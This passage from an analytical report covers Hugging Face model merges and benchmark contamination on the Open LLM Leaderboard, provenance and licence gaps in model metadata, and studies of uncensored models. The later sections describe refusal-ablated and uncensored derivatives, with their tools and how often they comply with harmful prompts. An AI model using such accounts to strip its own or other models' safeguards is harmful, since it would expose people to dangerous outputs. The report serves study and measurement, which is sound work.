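*Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a count of merges, sorting the first version's entries by type. Its charts show the number of merges growing quickly from the start of 2024 and approaching the number of chat models, though fine-tuned models were still the largest group. The paper gives no percentages, and it probably undercounts merges because it leaves out models that Hugging Face had flagged for problems such as contamination.

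The average score of merges barely rose over time, while the averages for most other model types rose. Vake and colleagues suggest this is because merges were new and started with high scores. People were mostly merging models that already scored well.

Merges' share of the leaderboards is hard to calculate from the archived results because the labels are unreliable. In 14 consecutive rows for the account prithivMLmods in Hugging Face's table for the second version, the model type column lists two models as merges, the base model column marks all 14 as merges, and a column headed "Merged" marks none. The archive of the first version, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, has about 7,260 rows, too many to check by hand.

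### The top places

The record of top places is better, though it consists of snapshots that people took for other reasons.

| Date | Models compared | Merges near the top |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | All sizes | At least five of the top 20, and probably more |
| January 2024 | 7B | Apparently every model above NeuralBeagle14-7B, itself a fine-tuned merge |
| Late January 2024 | 7B | First place |
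| June 2024 | A hand-picked list for the second version | None of the top ten |
| Late 2024 | All sizes | An unknown number in the top 50, some of them not labelled as merges |
| Early 2025 | Up to 14B | First and seventh place |

The December figure comes from a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. The user HDiffusion listed ten entries in the top 20 that seemed to descend from models trained on TruthfulQA questions. Two turned out to rely on a cleaned version of the data. Of the other eight, five were merges or fine-tunes of merges, and two more probably were, but their pages had disappeared. HDiffusion was looking only for this source of contamination, so the top 20 may have contained other merges.

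These were 7B models that ranked above models several times their size. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* (ajibawa-2023), a discussion from the same month, one user asked whether a 7B model should really rank above every 70B version of Llama 2.

The evidence is strongest for January. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that all the 7B models scoring higher than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and described the ones on the list as merges. Yu and colleagues, who invented the DARE merging method, then took first place among 7B models with a merge called supermario_v2, which still held that place on 28 January.

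There is too little evidence to claim that merges dominated among large models. The top ten of June 2024 contained no merges, but Hugging Face had started the new version of the leaderboard with models that its staff and users had picked, mostly from well-known developers. In early 2025, a hobbyist reported on Hugging Face that their merge of Falcon3-7B models ranked first among all models with up to 14 billion weights, and that another of their merges ranked seventh. Merges could evidently still win in the smaller size classes after the tests changed, but two places in the top ten are too few to count as dominance.

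### Merging the winners

The leaderboard made it easy to choose models to merge. People could take two models near the top, merge them on a laptop and submit the result. If it scored a little higher, somebody else could use it in another merge. By the end of 2023, users were already complaining about merges of merges that combined eight or more models.

Maxime Labonne, whose tutorials taught many hobbyists to merge, wrote a program called automerger to automate the process. According to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the program picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them, using SLERP 40% of the time and DARE with TIES otherwise. The analysis covers 110 of the resulting models. In 47 of them, the base model (the one a merge starts from) was one of the same five models. The most common of the five, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp,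 was itself a merge.

The program tested its output on a different ranking, Yet Another LLM Leaderboard, so these data don't show whether its merges entered the top 20 and became parents themselves. The choice of parents was narrow, and the second most common base model was Experiment26-7B, which researchers later found to be contaminated.

Repeated merging within one family is a good way to preserve contamination. Suppose that two parents inherited the same weight changes $c$ from a contaminated ancestor, and each has added changes of its own, $a_1$ and $a_2$. An even merge gives

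$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c + a_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(c + a_2) = c + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2)$$

The merge keeps the inherited changes in full but halves the changes new to each parent. If the parents instead learned the answers to different tests, the merge can keep some of both sets of answers.

### From Garrulus to the top of the table

In January 2024, an experimenter at Berlin University of the Arts deliberately contaminated NeuralMarcoro14-7B, one of Labonne's models, to see what would happen. The new model, Garrulus, was trained for two rounds on slightly altered Winogrande questions, which took a few minutes on one graphics card, according to its model card, *UDKai_Garrulus*. It became the first 7B model to average more than 75% on the leaderboard. The card said in bold type that the model was "intentionally contaminated".

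A second model, Turdus, had only one round of the same training. Hromada (2024), in *udkai_Turdus*, asked readers to look at its scores on the other five tests before they flagged it:

| | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralMarcoro14-7B | 71.42 | 87.59 | 64.84 | 65.64 | 70.74 | 72.05 |
| Turdus | 73.38 | 88.56 | 64.52 | 67.11 | 67.70 | 72.25 |

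Hromada saw this as a sign that training on Winogrande questions improves a model's common sense more generally. But the average rose by only 0.2 points, and the maths score fell by three. The comparison also omits Winogrande, which counted for a sixth of the leaderboard score and is where the training would have helped most.

Other people then used Garrulus and Turdus as parents. MichaelKarpe found five entries that descended from one or the other and ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B. One of these entries covered an account's whole series of merges. One line of descent ran from Garrulus to the merge NexoNimbus-7B, and then to another merge, test2_3. Turdus was also used in published research, as a parent of supermario_v1, an earlier model by Yu and colleagues. It scored 85.64 on Winogrande, three points more than Beagle14-7B, a related model they list for comparison.

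Hugging Face flagged the models that MichaelKarpe had listed, which removed them from the leaderboard's default view but left them on the Hub. The process was slow because staff checked each report individually. In the same discussion, another user complained that they had reported Turdus two days earlier without result and could not report all its descendants because new accounts could post only once a day.

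Turdus may also have inherited contamination from its own parent. In rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, users traced Labonne's models back to Marcoroni-7B-v3. They suspected that model of contamination, and its makers had since deleted it. NeuralBeagle14-7B, which MichaelKarpe had used as a dividing line, shared this ancestry. The evidence against Marcoroni was circumstantial, but Labonne accepted that all these models should be flagged, including Labonne's own, and started rebuilding the "merge pyramid" from cleaner parents.

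Garrulus therefore spread even though its maker had been completely open about it. The makers of the later merges either didn't read the card or didn't mind, and anyone who looked only at the leaderboard would have seen a high score with no warning.

### Why Hugging Face hid merges

In December 2023, people who trained their own models were already asking for merges to have a separate leaderboard. One user, ajibawa-2023, complained that fine-tuning took a lot of effort, only for somebody to soon merge the finished model with others and overtake it. Hugging Face rejected a separate leaderboard because some merges were good. Instead, it introduced a "merge" tag that makers could add to their model cards, and a checkbox that used the tag to show or hide merges.

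The company later hid merges by default. A staff member explained why in gate369, *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. The maker of an ordinary fine-tune knows what went into the second round of training, but for a merge of merges, some of whose ancestors no longer exist, it is "almost impossible to get a clear view of the model lineage", so the maker can miss contamination. The staff member added that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, test results often stopped matching how well models worked in practice.

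gate369, who claimed to have reached first place several times, objected that the site hid merges alongside flagged and deleted models, which made merging look like cheating. It also still showed mixture-of-experts models, which combine several specialised parts and which hobbyists sometimes assemble from existing models. The complaint about stigma was fair. A carefully documented merge of two clean models disappeared from view along with the descendants of Turdus. But the company had no quick way to tell them apart, and after other users explained the contamination problem, gate369 agreed that people should choose parents more responsibly.

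Some users blamed the tests. A model maker called fblgit described the flagging as a witch hunt and argued that Hugging Face should replace GSM8K instead of flagging most of the top 50 models. Hugging Face replaced it a few months later, along with the other five tests.

Hiding merges also gave makers a reason to leave off the tag. According to Hugging Face's code log, the company began flagging mislabeled merges, and makers could get the flag removed by correcting the label. The problem persisted on the second version of the leaderboard. In late 2024, fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that models described as merges by their makers had been entered as non-merges. fblgit gave Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b as an example and said there were more in the top 50. Hugging Face offered to flag any that users reported. fblgit, who was competing with these models,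 replied that models that weren't contaminated shouldn't be flagged and that correcting their labels would be enough.

Once the filter was in place, the default table contained no correctly tagged merges, however well they scored. This affects any attempt to measure the dominance of merges from what visitors saw.

### How inflated the scores were

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) developed a test for contamination that needs no access to training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo write around 1,000 new questions in the style of each benchmark, then compared a model's scores on the old and new questions. A gap much larger than that of other models suggests that the model had seen the old questions. The test caught 98% of the models they had contaminated themselves and accurately estimated the effect on their scores.

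They then tested the three 7B models ranked highest on 4 May 2024: Mistroll-7b-v2.2, Experiment26-7B and multi_verse_model. Each model's GSM8K score was inflated by about 9 points. It isn't clear that any of the three was a merge, but Experiment26-7B was a frequent parent of merges in the automerger data.

The same study estimated that the GSM8K score of Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral AI's original release and the ancestor of many 7B merges, was inflated by about 8 points. Its descendants could have inherited some of that inflation even if no hobbyist fine-tuned a model on leaked questions or merged in a model trained on them.

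*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that contamination put merges on top. Xiao and Cheng compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination had raised most scores by similar amounts, so it barely changed the order.

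But these were models from the main developers' families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, not hobbyists' merges. The study also included models that researchers had contaminated on purpose, which are more like the descendants of Garrulus. On a reworded version of GSM8K, one of these fell 10 places and another, trained at a higher learning rate, fell 17. Uneven contamination can therefore change a ranking, and scores at the top of the 7B table were so close that a small advantage was enough to change the order. The merge supermario_v2 took first place with an average of 75.49, while one of its parents had 75.29.

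Luck matters too when thousands of models compete. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a model that answers 71% of them correctly has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{1319}} \approx 1.25 \text{ points}$$

If 100 equally good models were tested and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. The real effect is smaller because related merges get many of the same questions right and wrong, but it still favours anyone who makes many merges and submits the best. Dekoninck and colleagues warn about this because makers of merges often use benchmark scores to choose their settings.

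### Whether merging helps at all

Hitit and colleagues made random merges of public fine-tunes, which show what merging does without this selection. For each method, the table gives the share of merges that beat the unmodified starting model and the average change in score. With two parents, each figure covers 60 merges, but with all 12 it covers only four, one per starting model.

| Method | Two parents: share better | Two parents: change in points | Twelve parents: share better | Twelve parents: change in points |
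|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | −0.02 | 100% | +1.02 |
| TIES | 78% | +0.11 | 75% | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53% | +0.02 | 100% | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% | −4.52 | 100% | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72% | +0.06 | 100% | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | −1.41 | 0% | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33% | −0.47 | 0% | −5.36 |

Model Stock stays closer to the starting model when the parents disagree. The last four rows involve newer techniques that reshape the main patterns in the weight changes. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the starting model than the other methods, which probably explains why they did so badly.

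Plain task arithmetic did no better than chance with two parents, the most that SLERP can combine, and became reliable only with six or more parents. The gain of about one point is small but probably real, since the researchers chose the parents at random and only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their starting model. Combining many mediocre fine-tunes seems to keep some of what they learned and cancel some of the damage.

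The study also reports that, for three of the four starting models, task arithmetic usually beat the best single fine-tune. That comparison looks unreliable, because the same table shows that 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes also beat the supposed best one.

Stronger results come from merging models with clearly different skills. Yu and colleagues merged WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions well but scored 2.2 on GSM8K, with WizardMath-13B, which scored 64.2. The merged model scored 66.3 and followed instructions almost as well as WizardLM. However, it scored only 28.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with WizardLM's 36.6.

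Some of the other gains they report are less impressive than they first appear. They highlight a 19.57% improvement on MBPP, another programming test, from merging WizardLM with a model fine-tuned for code. That is the merge's gain over the code model, 33.0 against 27.6. WizardLM alone scored 34.0, so the merge was slightly worse than its stronger parent.

Users' opinions of the leaderboard's merges were also mixed. One frequent tester estimated that go-bruins-v2.1.1, which averaged about 75, deserved a score closer to 66. Others said it was the best model they had tried for role-play, dialogue and humour. Both opinions could be right, because the leaderboard didn't test those abilities. Merging can produce a useful model, especially from parents with different strengths, but the high rankings of merges in early 2024 are poor evidence that they were generally more capable than the models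 they outranked.

### Where derivatives are ranked now

The Open LLM Leaderboard no longer ranks new models. Hugging Face employee burtenshaw announced its retirement on 14 March 2025, and the latest detailed results in Hugging Face's archive date from that month. burtenshaw recommended several specialised leaderboards instead, including Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. One commenter, whose own model had done well, objected that the replacements mostly rank models from large developers and leave hobbyists nowhere to compare their work.

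Hobbyists do have an alternative. As of July 2026, Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes a system in which anyone can propose test scores for any model, including merges. The scores appear on the model's page and on a leaderboard for that test, with a badge showing whether they are verified or came from the community. The Open LLM Leaderboard was created to test every model under the same conditions, which this system does not require.

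Uncensored models have their own ranking, the Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard, which Hugging Face's *Hug Contributors Leaderboard* still listed in August 2026. This ranking scores models on their knowledge of sensitive subjects and how readily they answer, so a model can rise by refusing less without becoming more capable.

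## How well is their origin documented?

Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name a parent, while about two thirds have a model card. The uncensored models and merges in researchers' censuses often have more detailed records, partly because the researchers used metadata to find them. Merges have the best records of parentage, since merging software writes much of the card. But even a full card usually leaves out details needed to rebuild or check the model, and the licence often changes or disappears between parent and child.

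### How many models name a parent or have a card

People cite Horwitz and colleagues as reporting both that fewer than 30% of models name a parent and that over 60% of the map of models is unknown, mainly because uploaders don't name parents. These figures are compatible, since the first means that more than 70% of models name no parent, and "over 60%" is a looser way of putting that.

Their own data support the lower figure. They started with 1.3 million models and removed those with no recorded parent or child, which left about 400,000. Some of these were founders of families, which have recorded children but no recorded parent. If the founders are the 33,870 "source models" they mention elsewhere, about 366,000 models, or 28% of the total, had a recorded parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives almost the same share for a larger Hub, 568,496 of 1,922,385 models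 (29.6%).

Some of the other 70% have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch, but nobody has worked out how many.

Published figures conflict on how many models have a model card. Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over 50% of models have no card and in others that over 60% have none, citing earlier papers. Laufer and colleagues requested the card of every model and received 1,247,149 cards for 1.86 million models, or 67%.

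| Source | Models covered | Name a parent | Have a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | 1.3 to 1.5 million | Fewer than 30% | Under 50% or under 40%, depending on the passage |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | Not reported | 67% |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1.92 million | 29.6% | Not reported |

The Hub's growth can't explain the gap. If at most half of 1.5 million models had cards, there were at most 750,000 cards. Even if all 360,000 models added before Laufer and colleagues' count had cards, the total would have been at most 1.11 million, over 100,000 fewer than their 67% implies. Uploaders may have written the missing cards for old models later, but it is more likely that the lower figures rest on older data or a stricter definition of a card. The 67% is the better figure because Laufer and colleagues collected the text themselves, but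 it is generous, since they counted cards as short as 11 characters.

They also found that nearly every model with recorded relatives has a card, and that most models without cards have no recorded relatives. This is partly circular, because uploaders name a model's parent in the metadata at the top of its card, so a derivative without a card will usually appear to have no relatives.

Models that people use are more likely to have a card. *Permissive-Washing* found no card for 18.4% of 6,664 models in the supply chains of software applications. But a card may contain little information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) took a snapshot of 2.94 million models and examined the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It used a program that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what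 went into the model. All the lists had their required fields, but those do little more than identify the model. The fields for limitations, safety risks and environmental impact mostly contained little or nothing. Some of that information may be in the card's text in a form the program couldn't extract.

### What the makers of uncensored models disclose

For a study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed the metadata of 11,598 uncensored models. They could identify the general method, such as merging or compression, for 98% of the models, but details were much scarcer.

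| Method | Models | What the maker disclosed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | The kind of training | 562 | 35% |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | The training data | 637 | 39% |
| Refusal ablation | 548 | The script | 180 | 33% |
| Merging | 744 | The merging tool | 583 | 78% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. A reader can see what a linked ablation script does, but can't tell which settings the maker of a merge used from the name MergeKit alone. For most of the 562 trained models, the record names only a technique that trains a small number of weights, which is useful to know but doesn't show what the model learned.

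*Permissive-Washing* reports that only 7.1% of models across the Hub name a dataset. Most of the gap between that figure and the 39% for training data exists because the Hub-wide figure includes quantized copies and merges, whose makers did no training. When all 11,598 uncensored models are counted, the 637 that name their training data make up 5.5%.

All four shares are probably too high for uncensored models in general, because Lin and colleagues found most of their models by searching metadata. A model with a blank card and an uninformative name would not have been included in the census. Annotators also recognise a merge largely from the tags and text that merging tools write, so a merge whose maker deleted them might not be counted as a merge, and so wouldn't lower the 78%.

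In the 10a Labs census, about 730 of the originals (21%) showed no sign of the technique used, and about 590 (17%) were ablated but had no tool named. The company could trace nearly all the repositories to a developer's model family, but a name like Larch-8B-abliterated is often enough for that, so uploaders may not have filled in the base_model field.

### Why merges leave a better record

The difference probably arises because merging programs usually add the parent models to the model card automatically, so a maker who wants to omit them has to delete them. Of the 583 uncensored merges that listed a tool, 538 listed MergeKit and 42 listed LazyMergeKit, a program based on it.

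Most makers of ablated models in the same census had no equivalent. They ran a script and then decided whether to mention it. The 180 who mentioned one cited only six different scripts, so the low rate of disclosure doesn't seem to come from everyone using private code.

If automation explains the difference, records of ablated models should improve as their makers move to standard programs, and there is some sign of this. Heretic accounts for about 820 of the 10a Labs originals, while 590 ablated models had no named tool. So at least 58% of the ablated originals had an identifiable tool, up from the 33% with a cited script in Lin and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because 10a Labs doesn't explain whether it recognised the tool from a card, a tag or the model's name.

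The Hub's relation types give little information about how ablated models were made. In Hub metadata from March 2025, huihui-ai's QwQ-32B-abliterated is listed as a "finetune" of QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, although the maker's tags include "abliterated". The types can also be wrong for ordinary copies. Horwitz and colleagues found some models that were wrongly labelled "quantized" and some quantized models without that label. In the March 2025 metadata, Nvidia's 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 has the label "finetune".

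### What a full card can leave out

Suppose the card for Nightlark-8B, the invented merge from the first section, names both parents and MergeKit. By the standards of the Hub this is a good record, but it could still lack:

- The exact version of each parent. The base_model field names a repository, and the owner can replace the files in it later. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files didn't show up in the version name or the documentation.
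- The order of the edits. If someone merges A and B evenly and then merges the result evenly with C, the final model is half C and a quarter each of A and B. Starting with B and C would make it half A. The base_model field could list the same three names either way.
- The mixing weights. A MergeKit recipe contains them, but the base_model field has no place for them. From the metadata alone, a parent that contributed 2% looks the same as one that contributed 50%.
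- The training data. A merge inherits something from the data behind every parent, so a reader needs all the parents' records. If each parent had a 39% chance of naming its data, as in Lin and colleagues' census, both parents of a two-way merge would do so only about 15% of the time.
- Safety tests. Larch-8B's developer may have published some, but they don't apply to a model that contains half of an edit against refusals.

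Model names don't make up for these gaps. Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 different naming practices, and only 17% of the derivatives they studied had names that mentioned the kind of modification. They also found that people used version numbers rather arbitrarily, since the kinds of change behind a major new version, such as a move from v1 to v2, didn't differ significantly from those behind a minor one.

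### Tracing a real merge

QwQ-32B-Snowdrop-v0, which the account trashpanda-org uploaded on 8 March 2025, is a well-documented merge by the standards of the Hub. Its metadata on 11 March gave its relation type as "merge", included a MergeKit tag and listed four parents.

| Model | What the metadata tells a reader |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Snowdrop-v0 | A merge of the four models below; no licence or training data |
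| QwQ-32B | Alibaba's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B; Apache 2.0 licence; no training data |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Marigold-v0 | Only a name in the merge's entry |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Marigold-v0-exp | Only a name in the merge's entry |
| Qwen2.5-32B | The parent of QwQ-32B, and probably of both Marigold models |

Of the four parents, Qwen2.5-32B probably served as $B$ in the merge formula, because it is itself the parent of QwQ-32B and, going by their names, of both Marigold models. The Hub's field lists all four without distinguishing their roles, so a reader needs the recipe to learn each one's role.

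The version of QwQ-32B used in the merge is also uncertain, because the merge's metadata doesn't identify it. Alibaba last changed the model's repository on 11 March, three days after the merge appeared. That change may have affected only the model card, but anyone who wanted to repeat the merge would have to check the repository's history.

A reader can trace the merge through QwQ-32B to Qwen2.5-32B but no further, because Alibaba hasn't published the texts it trained that model on. The merge's own record names the Marigold models but not what they were made from. To learn what their makers trained them on, a reader has to find the models' pages, which may not include this information.

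Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of their 33,870 source models, or about 5%, were no longer on the Hub. One of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, had left 3,038 broken references. The researchers restored it to their map by hand, but a visitor following the link would not have found the page.

### How cards change down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, and roughly half as long. That implies averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children. Both are well above the median of 2,073 characters for all cards, probably because a few very long cards raise the averages.

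A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since someone who quantizes a model has little to add and can refer readers to the parent's page. Some of the drop in length comes from comparing companies, which have staff to write documentation, with hobbyists. A short card is a problem when the parent's page disappears, or when the child differs from its parent in ways the card doesn't mention.

More of the text in derivatives' cards also comes from templates. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues saw these phrases only in fine-tunes and adapters, and suggest that the software for merging and quantizing doesn't produce them. But MergeKit does write cards, so a search for these two phrases must miss its template. The true share of template cards is therefore probably higher than 30%.

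Gaps in the record also affect what researchers conclude about whole families of models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) estimated the missing entries for 141,654 models and examined the sequences of modifications, such as fine-tuning followed by quantization. It found 155 different sequences after filling in the gaps, compared with about 76 declared by uploaders. Seven of the declared sequences disappeared because they turned out to be parts of longer ones. The new entries are estimates, so the 155 may include some mistakes, but a study that relies only on declared parents will miss some of the variety.

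### Licences drift towards fewer conditions

A licence states what a model's makers allow others to do with it, so its conditions should carry over to anything derived from the model, but often they don't. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence had changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

Most of the changes make the licence more permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, which restricts sexually explicit uses. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions. People also replace licences that forbid commercial use with ones that allow it.

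To test how consistent the direction was, Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of 20 common licences that best fitted the changes. It matched the more frequent direction for 132 of 140 pairs (94%). A best-fitting order would match more than half of the pairs even if people changed licences at random, but 94% is too high to be chance. Laufer and colleagues suggest that makers care more about openness than about the small risk that someone will enforce the original terms. Some makers may not have read the terms.

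*Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) points out that a derived model can sometimes have a more permissive licence than its parent without breaking the parent's terms. A stricter licence can be a violation if the parent's licence requires derivatives to keep the same terms. The same study found 55 models with one licence in their metadata and another named in the card.

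### What the audits count as a conflict

Recent audits report alarming rates of licence conflict, but they count different things.

| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* | 908,449 models on Hugging Face | 55.46% have a compliance risk, a conflict or missing information |
| *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) | Links in the supply chains of software that uses language models | 52% (35,726) have conflicts |
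| Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* | Models that developers built into applications | 35.5% of these moves drop restrictive clauses |

Missing licences account for part of the first two results. Han and colleagues flag any model whose licence is absent or unknown, and the most common "incompatible" pairs in *Hidden Licensing Risks* include Apache 2.0 with no licence and MIT with no licence. Without a licence, nobody has clear permission to reuse a model, but that is different from breaking the parent model's terms. Han and colleagues describe their flags as rough indications of risk, not legal findings.

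Missing licences are especially common among adapters. Han and colleagues found none for 56.67% of them.

A merge can have a good record of its parents and still lack a licence, as Snowdrop does. A merging program can copy the parents' names from the recipe, but the recipe contains no licence, so the maker has to choose one.

Han and colleagues report a licence drift rate of 8.05% for fine-tunes, lower than the 14.98% that Laufer and colleagues report. The difference doesn't show that makers have become more careful, because Laufer and colleagues counted any change of licence. Their links also probably include derivatives other than fine-tunes, since they found only 191,072 fine-tuning links in total.

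### When the parents' licences differ

Choosing a licence for a merge can be difficult even for a careful maker, because the terms of every parent may apply while the Hub records only one licence per model. Read literally, some common combinations work like this:

| One parent | Other parent | What the maker of the merge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | MIT | Publish under either and keep both notices |
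| Apache 2.0 | Creative Commons, non-commercial | Publish for non-commercial use |
| GPL 3.0 | Creative Commons, non-commercial and share-alike | Nothing public, since each licence demands terms that the other forbids |
| Any | Creative Commons, no derivatives | Keep the merge private |
| Any | No licence | Ask the owner for permission |

Han and colleagues note that licences differ in how they define a derivative, and that many common ones were written for software or for text and images. It isn't obvious that averaging two sets of weights creates an adaptation in a licence's sense of the word.

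The problem grows with each generation. If Larch-8B-Story forbids commercial use but Nightlark-8B's card says Apache 2.0, somebody who quantizes Nightlark will probably copy "Apache 2.0", and a company that checks only the quantized model's page will see no restriction. This also affects figures in earlier sections. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 98 uncensored models behind commercial websites had licences forbidding commercial use, but they judged each model by its own licence. They would have missed any model whose licence omitted a restriction from its parents, so the true number could be higher.

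*Permissive-Washing* found no separate licence file for 93.4% of the 6,664 models it examined. A metadata entry such as "mit" identifies the licence, but the MIT licence requires people to include its text and the copyright notice with every copy.

### Attempts to fill in the parents

Hugging Face has tried to improve the record after models are uploaded. Its *Librarian Bots* project, led by the company's machine learning librarian, uses machine learning to improve metadata across the Hub. One of the project's tools lets visitors look up the models derived from a given model. Automated accounts also propose missing entries for the model's owner to accept, as one owner did in Librarian Bot, *Add base_model information to model*. Staff make some requests themselves, and an owner accepted one in davanstrien, *Add base_model metadata*.

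Hugging Face also organised a volunteer sprint to fill in base_model fields. It asked volunteers to leave a field alone if they weren't sure, because it considered a wrong entry worse than none, and to check with the owner in doubtful cases. If a model had several possible parents, they were to prioritise the most direct ancestor. That works for a chain of fine-tunes, but a merge has several direct ancestors, so entering only one would make the record misleading.

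Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published any measurement of the effect. The share of models that name a parent hardly changed between the two counts at the start of this section, rising from about 28% of 1.3 million models to 29.6% of 1.92 million. The Hub grew by about 620,000 models between the counts, while the number naming a parent rose by about 200,000. Even if that whole increase came from new models, only about a third of the new models named a parent. Horwitz and colleagues filled in some missing parents by hand, and this slight difference in method between the counts could hide a small improvement.

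Persuading the busiest uploaders to name parent models may achieve more than correcting pages one at a time. In *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c, a member of staff, asked bartowski, who publishes quantized copies of many models, to fill in the base_model field. bartowski liked the result and promised to include it from then on, and the account's March 2025 copy of QwQ-32B does name its parent. Such uploaders produce pages in bulk, often with software, so one change to their template can add the parent to every later copy.

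## Does the label on a model tell you how it behaves?

You can usually tell how a model behaves from its label, if it has one. In two tests, models classed as uncensored answered 69% and 80% of harmful requests, compared with about 20% for ordinary models. But individual models vary widely, and merges and compressed copies of models that don't refuse can behave the same way without their names showing it. Labels are also probably less reliable than the tests suggest, because of how researchers chose the models.

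### Twenty models, fifty prompts

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts. The prompts covered harmful instructions, bias, misinformation, attempts to get around safeguards, and subjects that EU or Chinese rules restrict. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj had DeepSeek's R1 model draft the prompts and then edited them, because developers might have trained their models on standard test sets.

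The gap is too large to be chance, but the 80% figure may not hold for Sokhansanj's whole census. Because the selection favoured large models, the smallest of the 20 has 14 billion weights, while the most common size in the census is about 8 billion. Half of the 20 have "Qwen" in their names and only three have "Llama", although Llama was the largest family in the census. In the preprint's results, those three complied with 46% of prompts on average, compared with 79% for the other 17. A sample with the census's mix of families might well have complied with fewer prompts.

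Of the 20 model names, 18 include "abliterated" or "uncensored", so the test provides little evidence about models that entered the census only because their cards mentioned "roleplay" or "unlock". The other two names contain none of the search terms. A search of names alone would have missed these two models, which complied with 96% and 88% of the prompts in the preprint's results.

### Why the preprint reported 74.1%

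GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj counted full and partial answers as compliance and everything else, including gibberish, as refusal. To check GPT-5's grades, Sokhansanj graded 300 answers by hand, and the two sets of grades matched on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases. Only one person did the hand grading, so the check doesn't show whether other people would have graded the answers the same way.

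The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported average compliance rates of 74.1% for the modified models and 18.8% for the unmodified ones, using the same 25 models. Its grader, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, was weaker and agreed with the hand grading 89.0% of the time. The published percentages fit 49 scored prompts per model better than 50. Assuming 49, the change of grader moved about 58 of the modified models' 980 answers from refusal to compliance, but only one of the unmodified models' 245.

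The weaker grader may have misclassified some strange but readable answers as errors. The preprint reported a notable rise in errors among modified models, but the final article classed only 3.2% of their answers as errors or nonsense, so treating gibberish as refusal barely changes the final figure. Counting partial answers matters more, because in the preprint the modified models fully answered only about 64% of the prompts.

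The preprint also gives a score for each model, which allows comparisons between some modified models and their own parents:

| Parent | Parent's compliance | Modified version's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | 59% |

All three modified versions have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, but the change in compliance ranged from 18 to 70 points. Across all 20 modified models, compliance ranged from 35% to 96%. The lowest scorer, an ablated derivative of Llama, complied less often than the unmodified DeepSeek model in the table. The overlap between modified and unmodified models may have disappeared when GPT-5 regraded the answers, since the modified models' scores rose and moved closer together.

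### Counting refusal phrases

Lin and colleagues tested more models but used a cruder measure of refusal. They gave 55 prompts to 84 models that their classifier had labelled uncensored and 22 ordinary ones. The prompts covered 11 categories, including fraud, privacy violations and adult content. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases like "As an AI language model, I cannot". By this measure, the uncensored models answered 69.3% of prompts and the ordinary ones 23.1%.

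The phrase count probably understates how often the uncensored models complied. GPT-4o also scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged 4.24. An average $a$ is only possible if a certain share $s$ of answers scored above the minimum:

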